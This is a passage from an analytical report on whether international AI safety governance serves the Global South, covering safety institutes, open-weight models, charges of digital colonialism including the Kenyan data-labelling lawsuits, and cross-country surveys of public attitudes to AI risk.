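Model risk and deployment risk overlap more than this contrast implies. Orembo cites an example from the UN Panel's report in which machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The fault is in the model, but it causes harm only where people rely on the translation. Developers could catch it with better language tests, like those the Network ran in Kiswahili. But testing a model on its own would not reveal that a bank had used it to reject market traders who have no payslips.

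Testing specialists already accept part of the criticism. A UN Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's science agency, told the Geneva session that benchmarks give only a first idea of how a system performs, and that evaluators also need evidence from real use. According to eTrade for all, panellists in Geneva agreed that safeguards must cover a system's whole life, not just its training.

Safety institutes could still reply that credit scoring belongs to consumer protection agencies and data protection authorities. An institute with 30 staff can't test frontier models and also inspect every algorithm in a welfare office. Galdon Clavell and Magaard answer that rich countries have other forms of scrutiny beneath their safety institutes, while most of the Global South does not. The British government counted 524 firms that offered AI assurance in 2024. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty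 International tried to audit an algorithm and couldn't get access to it. This is a strong reason to pay for local audits and give auditors a right of access, but it doesn't show that frontier testing institutes should do the audits.

Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies told the Brookings event that the definition of safety should be widened to include data sovereignty, economic resilience, local capacity and environmental sustainability. These are all reasonable goals for the Caribbean, but an institute responsible for all of them would have trouble deciding what to test. Maia Levy Daniel said at the same event that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety", and that most Latin American bills on AI require risk or impact assessments without explaining how to do them. She made an exception for Brazil's bill, which sets out a detailed method.

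Orembo is less convincing about the remedy when she says that countries outside the Network "deny themselves" a chance to shape the agenda. The Network has never published a rule for joining, so those countries may not have had a choice.

### Do safety rules hold latecomers back?

Officials rarely say outright that safety rules are a way to keep developing countries behind, and the worry shows more in what they ask for. Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecommunication (2026) reports that its minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, called in Geneva for shared computing resources and open-source models. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

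Open-weight models are the clearest test of the complaint that AI safety is a Western agenda. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models without asking permission. A programmer in Lagos can adapt one to Yoruba without paying an American company for every query. If governments stopped such releases because criminals can remove the safeguards, the programmer would lose that option, and companies that sell access to their own models would face less competition.

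Grace Chege of the ILINA Program said at the Brookings event that African developers had already used openly available models in health and education. She thinks openness can also improve safety, because more people can examine a model and hold its makers to account. But frontier companies decide on their own what to release, and she warned that leading countries increasingly want to withhold information about advanced models for national security and competitive reasons.

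So far, the international safety bodies have played little part in any restraint of this kind. None of the four summit declarations restricts open-weight models, and neither the Safety Report nor the Network has the power to do so. Open-weight models are also easy to find. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries choosing between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. The withholding that Chege describes stems at least as much from commercial and national rivalry as from concern about safety.

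Developing countries may also have their own reasons to want limits. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a release that helps a programmer in Lagos can also help Boko Haram. In Geneva, some speakers from developing countries wanted more regulation. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations, along with supervised trials so that its start-ups would not face undue hurdles. An academic from Mexico called for mandatory minimum standards for every country.

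Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety makes development possible. Kenyans took up the mobile money service M-PESA, they write, because strong security and institutional backing gave them confidence in it. By contrast, the Philippines spent over $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to consider local risks. These cases show that a poor country can waste a lot of money on technology that people don't trust or can't run safely. But they say little about whether rules for frontier developers would help Kenya or the Philippines. (Google is a donor to Brookings, which published the article.)

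The nuclear comparison also supports the critics' case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons, so a safety regime can prevent real dangers and still favour the countries that developed the technology first.

It is easier to support the narrower complaint that many different rules are costly to follow. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the Geneva session that fragmented rules are a particular burden on small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys gave the example of "transparency", which under an international standard means that a developer can explain a model, whereas under the EU's AI Act it means having evidence such as system logs. Ahmed said Infosys had tried and failed to build an AI tool to match up such requirements.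 A start-up in Dhaka would have far fewer people than Infosys to sort this out. Governments could keep their rules and still reduce the burden by making them compatible.

### Who was missing, and whose interests the agenda serves

The complaint about exclusion had broad support among delegates in Geneva. Pakistan's delegate asked governments to be "clear about how safety is defined, by whom, and for whose interest". The delegate said that a few states and firms set the standards, partly through safety institutes, and that developing countries then have to accept assurances they cannot verify. Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the session, said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". In her view, the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages researchers test.

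South Africa wanted to improve the rules that rich countries had started rather than discard them. Its delegate called for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance". Orembo reports that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. The United Nations transcript doesn't include that demand, but it seems to have a gap shortly before the end of the speech, so the delegate may well have made it. The delegate also credited the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and Japan's Hiroshima process, a set of voluntary rules for AI developers, with creating a shared baseline on safety.

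Practical barriers kept some people away. Geetha Raju, of an Indian university's Centre for Responsible AI, could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague presented her proposal for reporting AI incidents. Botswana and Togo were on the list of speakers but did not speak when the chairs called them. Austria did not speak when called either, so a country's absence does not by itself prove that it was excluded.

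After Geneva, developing countries repeated their demands for a larger role at the UN in September, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, go further. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for an approach to AI led by the Global South.

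The charge of exclusion is largely accurate. Only one of the Safety Report's 33 writers works outside Europe and North America, and only two of the Network's ten members belong to the Group of 77. But a claim about AI risk can be true wherever it comes from. For example, if testers in London find that a model can write working malware, that model is just as dangerous to people in Lima.

But research can leave things out because of who does it. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the Geneva session that people from the global majority often made up less than 5% of a benchmark. Developers relied on such tests and thought they were making progress. Segun and colleagues report that when Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems on a wider range of faces, the systems misclassified 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of light-skinned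 men. The earlier tests may have been accurate for the people they included, but they included too few people with dark skin to reveal the problem.

"Western" is a less accurate description of the interests that safety work serves. The US government has been one of the strongest opponents of international rules. It voted against the UN Panel, declined to back the 2026 Safety Report and did not sign the Paris summit statement. Some American companies have also been reluctant. Segun and colleagues note that governments became interested in safety institutes just as major technology companies were cutting back their own safety measures to release models faster. If the agenda were mainly a tool of American power, the US government would probably support it more.

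Whether a safety rule helps large American companies depends on the rule. Some rules may help them, even if they complain, because they can afford lawyers and testers that a new competitor can't. But a requirement to test only the most powerful models would cost OpenAI a great deal while adding no costs for a Kenyan start-up that builds smaller ones.

Countries outside the West also write AI safety rules. A speaker from Concordia AI told the Geneva session that China was drawing up binding safety standards for AI agents while planning to use agents across its economy. The speaker also described a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, where 100 experts worked on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Japan says about 70 countries and regions support the Hiroshima process. China, Japan and Singapore have more money and expertise than most countries, so "a few rich or powerful countries"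 describes the rule-makers better than "the West" does.

### What would answer each complaint

Whether current tests miss serious harms is a factual question that better evidence can help settle, but gathering that evidence requires funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think auditors would develop the necessary skills if paid work were available. They want development banks and foundations, which finance many of the AI systems, to require independent evaluations as a condition of funding. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union because Africa's 54 countries could not all build their own.

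How safety rules affect latecomers is also a question of fact, but the answer will differ from rule to rule. Before restricting open-weight models, for instance, a government could estimate how many local developers depend on them and how much the restriction would hinder criminals. Officials in Nigeria and Pakistan would need to take part, because they know better than officials in London who uses these models in their countries.

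Weighing a rare catastrophe against everyday exclusion is largely a question of values. Testing can show how likely each harm is, but not how much a society should sacrifice to prevent it. Governments have to decide that, ideally after consulting their citizens. They can reach different answers. An institute in Nairobi could put mobile money fraud first while one in London concentrates on biological weapons, and each could use the other's results.

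The complaint about exclusion is about who gets to take part, so no research finding can answer it. Even if a team of Europeans and North Americans wrote an excellent chapter on credit scoring in Karachi, Pakistan would still have had no say in it. Practical remedies include places on writing teams, money for travel, and invitations sent early enough for people to get visas.

Researchers may also produce a separate assessment. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a meeting in Geneva on 8 July that reviewed early findings from the first independent report on AI safety risks across the Global Majority. The report is probably the "Global South Safety Report" that Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, had mentioned in the safety session the day before. The researchers can choose which risks to study, but they will still need other governments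 to take their findings into account when writing rules.

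## Does the charge of digital colonialism fit safety governance?

Some critics think "exclusion" is too mild a word, and accuse rich countries and their companies of digital colonialism. Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese member of the UN Panel, used a similar phrase in an interview with RFI, the French international broadcaster. She applied it to companies that hire people in countries such as Kenya to label training data, pay them badly and expose them to traumatic material, and to companies that profit from African data without paying for it.

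The theory of digital colonialism is mostly about companies, and its main authors differ on what makes the relationship colonial. Applying the theory to the Safety Report or the Network takes several more steps of argument.

### What is taken, and by whom

*Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) argues that technology companies appropriate human life in the form of data, as colonisers once appropriated land. The companies record people's habits and relationships and turn them into something they can sell. *Digital Bandung*, an Ideas Letter essay critical of such comparisons, describes one of Couldry and Mejias's historical examples. Spanish conquerors in the Americas read out the *Requerimiento*, in a language the listeners didn't know, telling them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face enslavement. Couldry and Mejias compare this to clicking to accept a website's terms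 and conditions. On this account, data collection is colonial because companies take something on formally approved terms that the other side can't really assess, though this is as true of users in London as of users in Nairobi.

Kwet's (2019) version is more geographical. *Digital colonialism* uses South Africa as a case study to argue that American multinationals control the software, hardware and networks that other countries run on, and collect rent and data in return. A later essay by Kwet, also called *Digital colonialism*, compares this infrastructure to the ports and railways of earlier empires. In his view, the relationship is colonial because owning the infrastructure keeps the South permanently dependent. He found that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments, and some of the children who learn on its software will become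 programmers who prefer it.

Kwet sees the companies as part of an American empire, whereas Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, puts corporate profit at the centre. She argues that Western companies treat Africans as free raw material and that their products crowd out local ones. She cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons. She considers this colonial because the companies dominate Africans while claiming to know what they need. In 2016, for instance, Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented the project partly as humanitarian aid. Birhane rejects this business model but not AI as such, and she praises a Kenyan researcher and her team for a model that detects disease in cassava plants.

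Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, rely most on history. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper uses "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and it distinguishes metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries. In their account, companies and governments in metropoles use peripheries for cheap labour and for testing risky systems, and they take the power to make rules. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that they say tried its methods on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 before using them in the United States and Britain. Only the Nigerian case fits that order, because the American election and the Brexit vote were in 2016.

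### From companies to governance

Mohamed and colleagues begin to extend the charge to governance themselves, by asking whom AI standards protect and who gets to set them. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias look for a connection in law, through the German jurist Carl Schmitt's account of how colonialism related to international law. Both works are older than the Safety Report, the Network and the UN Panel. Applied to these bodies, the argument would need four premises:

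1. A few rich countries set the standards for safe AI.
2. Much of the data and labour behind safe AI comes from poorer countries.
3. The rich countries present their results as valid everywhere.
4. Countries that adopt the results become more dependent on the countries that produced them.

All four could be true of an arrangement that was unequal but not colonial. It is colonial only if the poorer countries also cannot refuse or change the terms.

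#### Who sets the standards

The Safety Report's list of writers and the Network's reliance on an American draft suggest that the premise about standards is largely true. Commercial certification is just as concentrated. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that almost all the recognised accreditation bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, are in the Global North. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) also point to the "Brussels Effect", by which EU rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them.

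But Okolo and Raji also describe standards developed in Africa. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 has its own categories of risk: environmental harm, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Like the Safety Report, the strategy is not binding. About 13 African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

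#### Who does the work

The best evidence for the premise about labour comes from Nairobi, where workers for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, labelled harmful text for OpenAI's safety filters. Training a filter this way exposes paid workers to the kind of text that the filter keeps from users.

Former workers have sued Sama over a different job, screening posts for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a South African whistleblower, began the litigation in 2022, and more than 180 other former moderators followed in 2023. According to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), they are seeking $1.6 billion. They describe low pay, long hours and too little counselling for people who watched videos of murder and child abuse. Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. Both sides could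 be right about the pay, because four times a low minimum wage can still be very little for such work.

Meta, which owns Facebook, says that Sama did the hiring and firing. Kenya's Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face proceedings in the country, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. This was a procedural step, although allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents it as a ruling for the moderators. The case was still before the court on 19 October. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

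Sama had meanwhile given up content moderation for Meta but kept labelling data for its AI. Meta ended the labelling contract in April 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the firm was winding down. The moderators may struggle to collect anything from a company in liquidation, so their right to sue Meta in Kenya now matters more.

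Kenyans still do this kind of work for other firms. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as underpaid and reports that the Data Labelers Association is organising them. The workers often deal with several layers of contractors. The Dutch research group SOMO found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work (cited in Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told Arends that she would be well paid and protected if she worked for Meta directly.

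The Kenyan case supports the premise for companies' own safety work, but much less for public governance. In the Network's joint tests, Kenya graded answers and wrote tasks while other institutes ran the models. The labour was divided unequally, but Kenya took part as a member, and Kenyans stand to gain if developers fix the failures the tests found.

The litigation also shows a limit to the colonial comparison. Colonial powers controlled the courts in their colonies, whereas Kenyan judges have claimed jurisdiction over one of the world's largest companies. It is not yet clear whether they can make the company pay.

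#### Are the results presented as universal?

Advice based on a sound result in one place can be wrong in another. Birhane gives the example of breast cancer screening. Mammograms work well in rich countries, but a 2019 study found that they are not an effective way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, often arrive with advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician work better for them. Similarly, a hospital in Kampala deciding whether to use a model may learn little from a good test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests in English.

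The safety bodies have been fairly open about this problem. The Safety Report and the Network's members have both pointed out that results in English may not hold in other languages. The premise fits better where a regulator or bank adopts a foreign standard without checking it against local conditions, though the regulator or bank is then partly responsible.

#### Does adoption deepen dependence?

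In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) makes the most direct case that international governance increases dependence. He describes much the same relationship as Kwet, though he doesn't use the word "colonialism". The UN Panel warned that a few firms in a few countries control AI. According to McNeil, the Panel also promoted the rapid spread of AI to the Global South, which would require computing power, expertise and investment from those same firms. Even a data centre built by a domestic company may run on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models, so the country would have more AI without much more control over it.

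McNeil thinks the proposed Global AI Fund could have the same effect. If technology companies contribute models, computing power and training, recipient countries will still rely on those companies. He criticizes the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but its mandate doesn't allow it to recommend anything. His criticism applies better to the UN as a whole, which he concedes cannot bind anyone.

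The argument is also a forecast, since governments haven't yet decided who would pay into the fund or how much. To show that the fund would deepen dependence, McNeil would need to compare it with what would happen otherwise. Without UN help, a health ministry in Malawi may well buy a subscription from an American company rather than build its own model, and it would have less bargaining power than a group of countries. Developing countries also asked for this help, so it would be odd to say the North simply imposed it.

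McNeil criticises the spread of AI, not safety work. But safety work could also create dependence, through certification. If lenders or foreign customers began to demand ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a Kenyan software company might have to pay a European body for one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the certificate covers an organisation's procedures and documents, not how its AI system behaves, so the company could pay without making anyone safer. Few organisations in the Global South have adopted the standard so far, so this dependence is still mostly hypothetical.

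### Can poorer countries refuse?

Defenders of the safety bodies can argue that colonies had no choice, whereas nobody has to follow the Safety Report or the UN Panel, join the Network or sign a summit declaration. Developing countries have also refused international texts before. Mohamed and colleagues report that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a 2019 G20 summit declaration on data flows, because they did not think it reflected their concerns.

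Supporters of the charge can answer that a state may be formally free to choose but have few real alternatives. Advice can become rules, as it did in the EU after Seoul, and exporters may have to follow them to sell in Europe. Mohamed and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that developing countries will have to negotiate with whichever country supplies most of their AI software, China or the United States, and will become economically dependent on it.

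This reply is convincing about technology but less so about safety governance. A government may lose useful services if it rejects frontier models, but it loses only advice if it ignores the Safety Report. If anything, countries that can't check a model themselves need more of this safety work, so long as they can question it.

### Local elites and other suppliers

The colonial comparison can also obscure people in the Global South who benefit. The Ideas Letter points out that empires ruled largely through compradors, local middlemen who traded or governed on the colonisers' behalf. The literature on digital empire tends to leave them out and divide the world into colonisers and colonised.

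Birhane's examples include many people who fit neither group. Local technologists and investors head some of the start-ups she criticises, and she describes African officials at a conference in Morocco applauding new AI tools while paying little attention to the harms. Birhane sees digital lending as a way to profit from the debts of the poor, with foreign shareholders taking most of the dividends from Safaricom, the company behind M-PESA. But the Kenyan government owns 35% of Safaricom and collects dividends too. If it protects lenders from scrutiny, the charge of colonialism covers only some of those responsible.

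A government can also use the language of sovereignty for its own purposes. The Ideas Letter observes that authoritarian states have been the most effective at bringing the internet under national control, often to silence opponents. A minister who dismisses foreign safety tests as colonial may be defending the country's interests or avoiding scrutiny of the government's facial recognition system.

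Not all the suppliers are Western, either. Birhane mentions that Zimbabwe was getting facial recognition technology from China. Kwet discusses China but argues that the United States is the dominant technology empire, with 76% of profits in software and IT services compared with China's 10%. His figures cover the world's largest listed companies and predate the boom in generative AI. A theory that covers only an American empire is likely to leave out part of the dependence that Chinese models and equipment can create.

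### Is domination the cause?

Some causes of unequal expertise have little to do with AI companies. Okolo and Raji cite estimates that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by age ten, and that only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Many top researchers move abroad for better pay and equipment. A country with these problems would have few AI safety specialists even if every foreign company treated it fairly.

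Decolonial theorists would answer that colonial rule helped to create these conditions. Mohamed and colleagues cite research that links present economic inequality to past colonial activity. That is plausible for many countries, but colonial history doesn't determine a country's position today. South Korea and Singapore were colonies, and both now belong to the Network. Singapore has led more of its joint testing than most former colonial powers have.

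Present governments also choose how much to spend on oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent of it for oversight and governance. Brazil could train many more auditors with a small part of the rest, without needing any foreign company's agreement.

### What the charge adds

A relationship is colonial, rather than just unequal, when one side has more because of what it takes from the other and uses its position to keep the terms in place. In the Kenyan case, inequality can explain why labelling is cheap in Nairobi, but the colonial account also covers why the work went there and who escapes responsibility for it. The answer is probably partly historical, since Kenya's large English-speaking workforce is a legacy of British rule. It is also partly contractual, since Meta could hire people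 through Sama and then argue in court that it wasn't their employer.

The charge can also explain why critics may remain dissatisfied after a body invites more countries or shares more tools. If the problem is control, and not only a shortage of computing power, free access would not solve it, because a country can receive a great deal of help and still have to accept the supplier's prices, safeguards and decisions about when to withdraw a model.

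Much of this insight can be expressed without the word "colonialism". The Ideas Letter says that calling transnational corporate power an "empire" adds little to the analysis, but does no harm and may help to mobilise people. "Dependence" would cover most of McNeil's argument and apply equally to Chinese suppliers, without suggesting that Kenya's membership of the Network resembles British rule. "Colonialism" is more useful for describing the labelling industry, where colonial history helps to explain who does the work.

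The difference between inequality and colonialism matters in practice to someone designing the Global AI Fund. A donor concerned only with inequality could count a year of free cloud services from Microsoft as progress for Malawi. If the donor also took the colonial charge seriously, they would ask whether Malawi's ministries could move their data and systems elsewhere when the year ended, and might pay for local engineers and open-weight models instead.

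## How do people in developing countries rank AI risks?

Officials, researchers and activists make most of the statements about what the Global South fears from AI, and surveys can check whether the public agrees. In most recent surveys, people in developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries, although the survey that covered the most poor countries found much more wariness. These results don't show whether people in developing countries are also less afraid of a catastrophe, which pollsters have rarely asked them about.

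### Three ways to measure worry

A survey can measure how many people worry about a risk, which risk worries them most, or whether they expect more good than harm from AI. These measures can lead to different conclusions, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Invented survey results | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to do more good than harm | 70% | 35% |
| Very worried about losing jobs to AI | 60% | 25% |
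| Very worried about fraud with AI | 55% | 20% |
| Very worried about humans losing control of AI | 45% | 30% |

People in Country A are twice as likely as people in Country B to be optimistic about AI, but more of them are very worried about losing control of it. Loss of control is still the least common of the three worries in Country A, while it is the most common in Country B. A journalist could use the same survey to report that people in Country A are relaxed about AI, that they fear losing control of it more than people in Country B do, or that they have more pressing worries.

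People can also become more hopeful and more nervous about AI at the same time. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries online in March and April 2025 for its annual AI Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of them said AI products made them nervous, up two percentage points from a year earlier, and that optimism also rose.

The claim that severe AI risk is a rich-country worry could mean that people in poor countries are less likely to fear a catastrophe, that they fear other things more, or that they feel more positive about AI in general. Most surveys measure only how people feel about AI in general.

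### Hope and fear by country income

In the newest large survey, people in high-income countries were more worried than people in middle-income countries about AI in general, job losses and inequality. Indians were less worried than people in middle-income countries as a whole. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* made these comparisons using data from Pew Research Center, an American non-profit that surveyed 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that the survey found pessimism about what AI will do to jobs and economic inequality. The survey included no low-income countries, such as Malawi.

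Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% were mainly excited. In many countries, the largest group was equally concerned and excited. About half of people in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, the highest shares in the survey. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that the share was 19% in India and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. South Korea is a rich country, so income can't fully explain the differences between countries.

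A 2026 poll by the British research firm Public First, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, shows a similar divide among more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about how AI would affect society, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

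How worried people seem also depends on the question. Six days after Pew published its pessimistic findings, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the polling company Gallup had found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. These findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy using AI and still expect other people to lose their jobs to it.

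The UN Development Programme (UNDP) found much more optimism about jobs than Pew did. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages. UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* reports that six in ten people expected AI to affect their own employment positively, and only 13% feared job losses. Part of the difference may come from asking people about their own work instead of jobs in general. AI has also changed a lot since UNDP did its survey.

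#### The World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, reached far more poor countries than any of these surveys, and its results look quite different. In 2021 it asked 125,000 people in 121 countries about AI. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% expected it mostly to harm them. Its *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected mostly harm, compared with 13% in Eastern Asia, and that people with lower incomes were also among the most wary.

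The charity suggested that people in some countries may see AI as reinforcing discrimination and global inequalities. This resembles the charge of digital colonialism, but a question about help and harm can't show why people answered as they did. Some may have been thinking of foreign companies and others of robots taking their jobs.

The regional pattern was different in the 2019 edition, for which the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance (2020) analysed answers from 154,195 people in 142 countries. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), 49% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with 47% in North America, 43% in Europe and 11% in East Asia. The shares in Latin America and North America were almost the same despite a large difference in income between the two regions.

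Both editions of the poll are older than ChatGPT, and many people have since used AI for the first time, so the poll can't show that Kenyans or Ethiopians are pessimistic today. But it is a reason not to assume that people in the poorest countries are as hopeful as respondents in Nigeria and India.

### Are people hopeful because they know less about AI?

The Hindustan Times suggests that people in middle-income countries may worry less because they don't know what AI can do. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were much more likely to have heard about AI. India ranked 34th of 37 countries by the share of people who had heard or read a lot about it. In the United States, awareness and worry rose together between 2022 and 2026. The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI grew from 38% to 52%, and the share mainly excited fell from 15% to 9%.

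The American figures don't show that awareness caused the worry, because AI also became much more capable over those four years, which gave people new reasons to be concerned. Within countries, people who know more about AI seem to be less worried about it. Axios notes that in Pew's 2025 survey, men and highly educated people were more likely both to know about AI and to be excited about it. If learning about AI generally made people afraid, one would expect these groups to be more worried than other people.

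People in poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, people in emerging economies see AI as a way to improve access to healthcare, public services and finance, while people in rich countries associate it with job losses, bias and disinformation. A family a day's journey from a doctor has good reason to be more excited about a medical chatbot than a family near a clinic. If so, optimism in poorer countries is a sensible judgment people make about their own situation, and more information might not change it.

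Age probably matters too. The Hindustan Times reports that older people in Pew's survey were more apprehensive than younger ones. Nigeria and India have much younger populations than Italy, so some of the gap between rich and poor countries may be due to age. *GlobeScan's survey of Gen Z* (people born from the late 1990s on) offers a rough check of this.

According to GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), only 13% of young Italians called the dangers of AI "very serious", although Italian adults as a whole were among the most concerned in Pew's survey.

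Indian adults were among the least concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, but 40% of young Indians told GlobeScan that its dangers were very serious, tied with young Americans for the highest share. The figure was 39% among young people in Indonesia and South Africa, 24% in Germany, 18% in France, 13% in China, and 12% in Thailand and Japan.

The wording of the survey questions may explain more of the Indian result than age, which can't explain it if young people are usually less worried. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so an Indian who felt a lot of both would not count as mainly concerned. GlobeScan asked how serious the dangers were, and the same person could answer "very serious" without being any less excited. India would then resemble the invented Country A.

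### Loss of control and extinction

Few pollsters have asked people in developing countries about the most severe risks. Ipsos did, in a survey of 34 countries that the World Economic Forum (2023) reported in the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Across these countries, 27% of respondents thought a rogue AI program could cause problems around the world that year. Concern was significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China.

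This is the most direct evidence against the idea that only rich countries worry about loss of control, but it is weak. The question was about a single year, and "rogue" could mean a system that escapes human control or one that only malfunctions badly. The survey is also more than three years old. Young people in China were among the least worried in GlobeScan's 2026 survey, though it used a different question.

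In the newer Public First poll, GZERO Media reports, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the 15 countries were emerging economies, so these answers probably did not all come from rich countries. But GZERO Media gives no figures by country for this fear, and people in Canada or Germany may have expressed it much more often than people in Nigeria or Vietnam.

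Public First asked about extinction in a separate poll for Politico, but only in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each country from 13 to 15 September 2026. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this almost certain. About half in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful systems. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that in several of the countries, most people would accept falling behind others if it meant a safer approach.

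These figures show that fear of extinction is common in rich countries, at least when some industry leaders are warning about it in the news. They can't show that it is less common elsewhere, because nobody asked Indians or Kenyans the question in the same poll. Nigerians' general optimism about AI isn't comparable either, because it comes from answers to different questions.

The wider polling record has the same gap. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, has 13 questions on extinction or catastrophic risk and 12 on superintelligence and loss of control. Each group covers only ten countries, compared with 121 in the World Risk Poll, though there may well be other polls that the database doesn't include.

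General questions about trust in AI are a poor substitute for asking people to rank risks, because people seem to have everyday tools in mind when they answer. Policy Magazine reports that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. But it also reports that worldwide confidence is 51% for tools such as translation and spam filters, and lower when people hear "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The high trust reported in the Middle East and Africa may therefore not extend to systems that can act without supervision.

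People may also welcome AI but want it restricted. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveys people around the world about AI in a series called Global Dialogues. In a round on AI agents, participants were cautiously optimistic, but nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that most held the builders primarily responsible. The results are worldwide, so they don't show whether Brazilians and Germans want different rules.

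### Who answers the surveys?

The surveys differ greatly in date and in how many countries they cover. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran one of the largest recent ones, described in the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) give the sample sizes for the Pew and UNDP surveys.

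| Survey | When | Countries | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2021 | 121 | 125,000 | Lloyd's Register Foundation |
| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 | Over 48,000 | University of Melbourne |
| Pew | January to April 2025 | 25 | 28,333 outside the United States | Pew Research Center |
| AI Monitor | March to April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Stanford HAI |
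| UNDP | Published in 2025 | 21 | Over 21,000 | Tech Brew |
| Public First | 2026 | 15 | Over 18,000 | GZERO Media |
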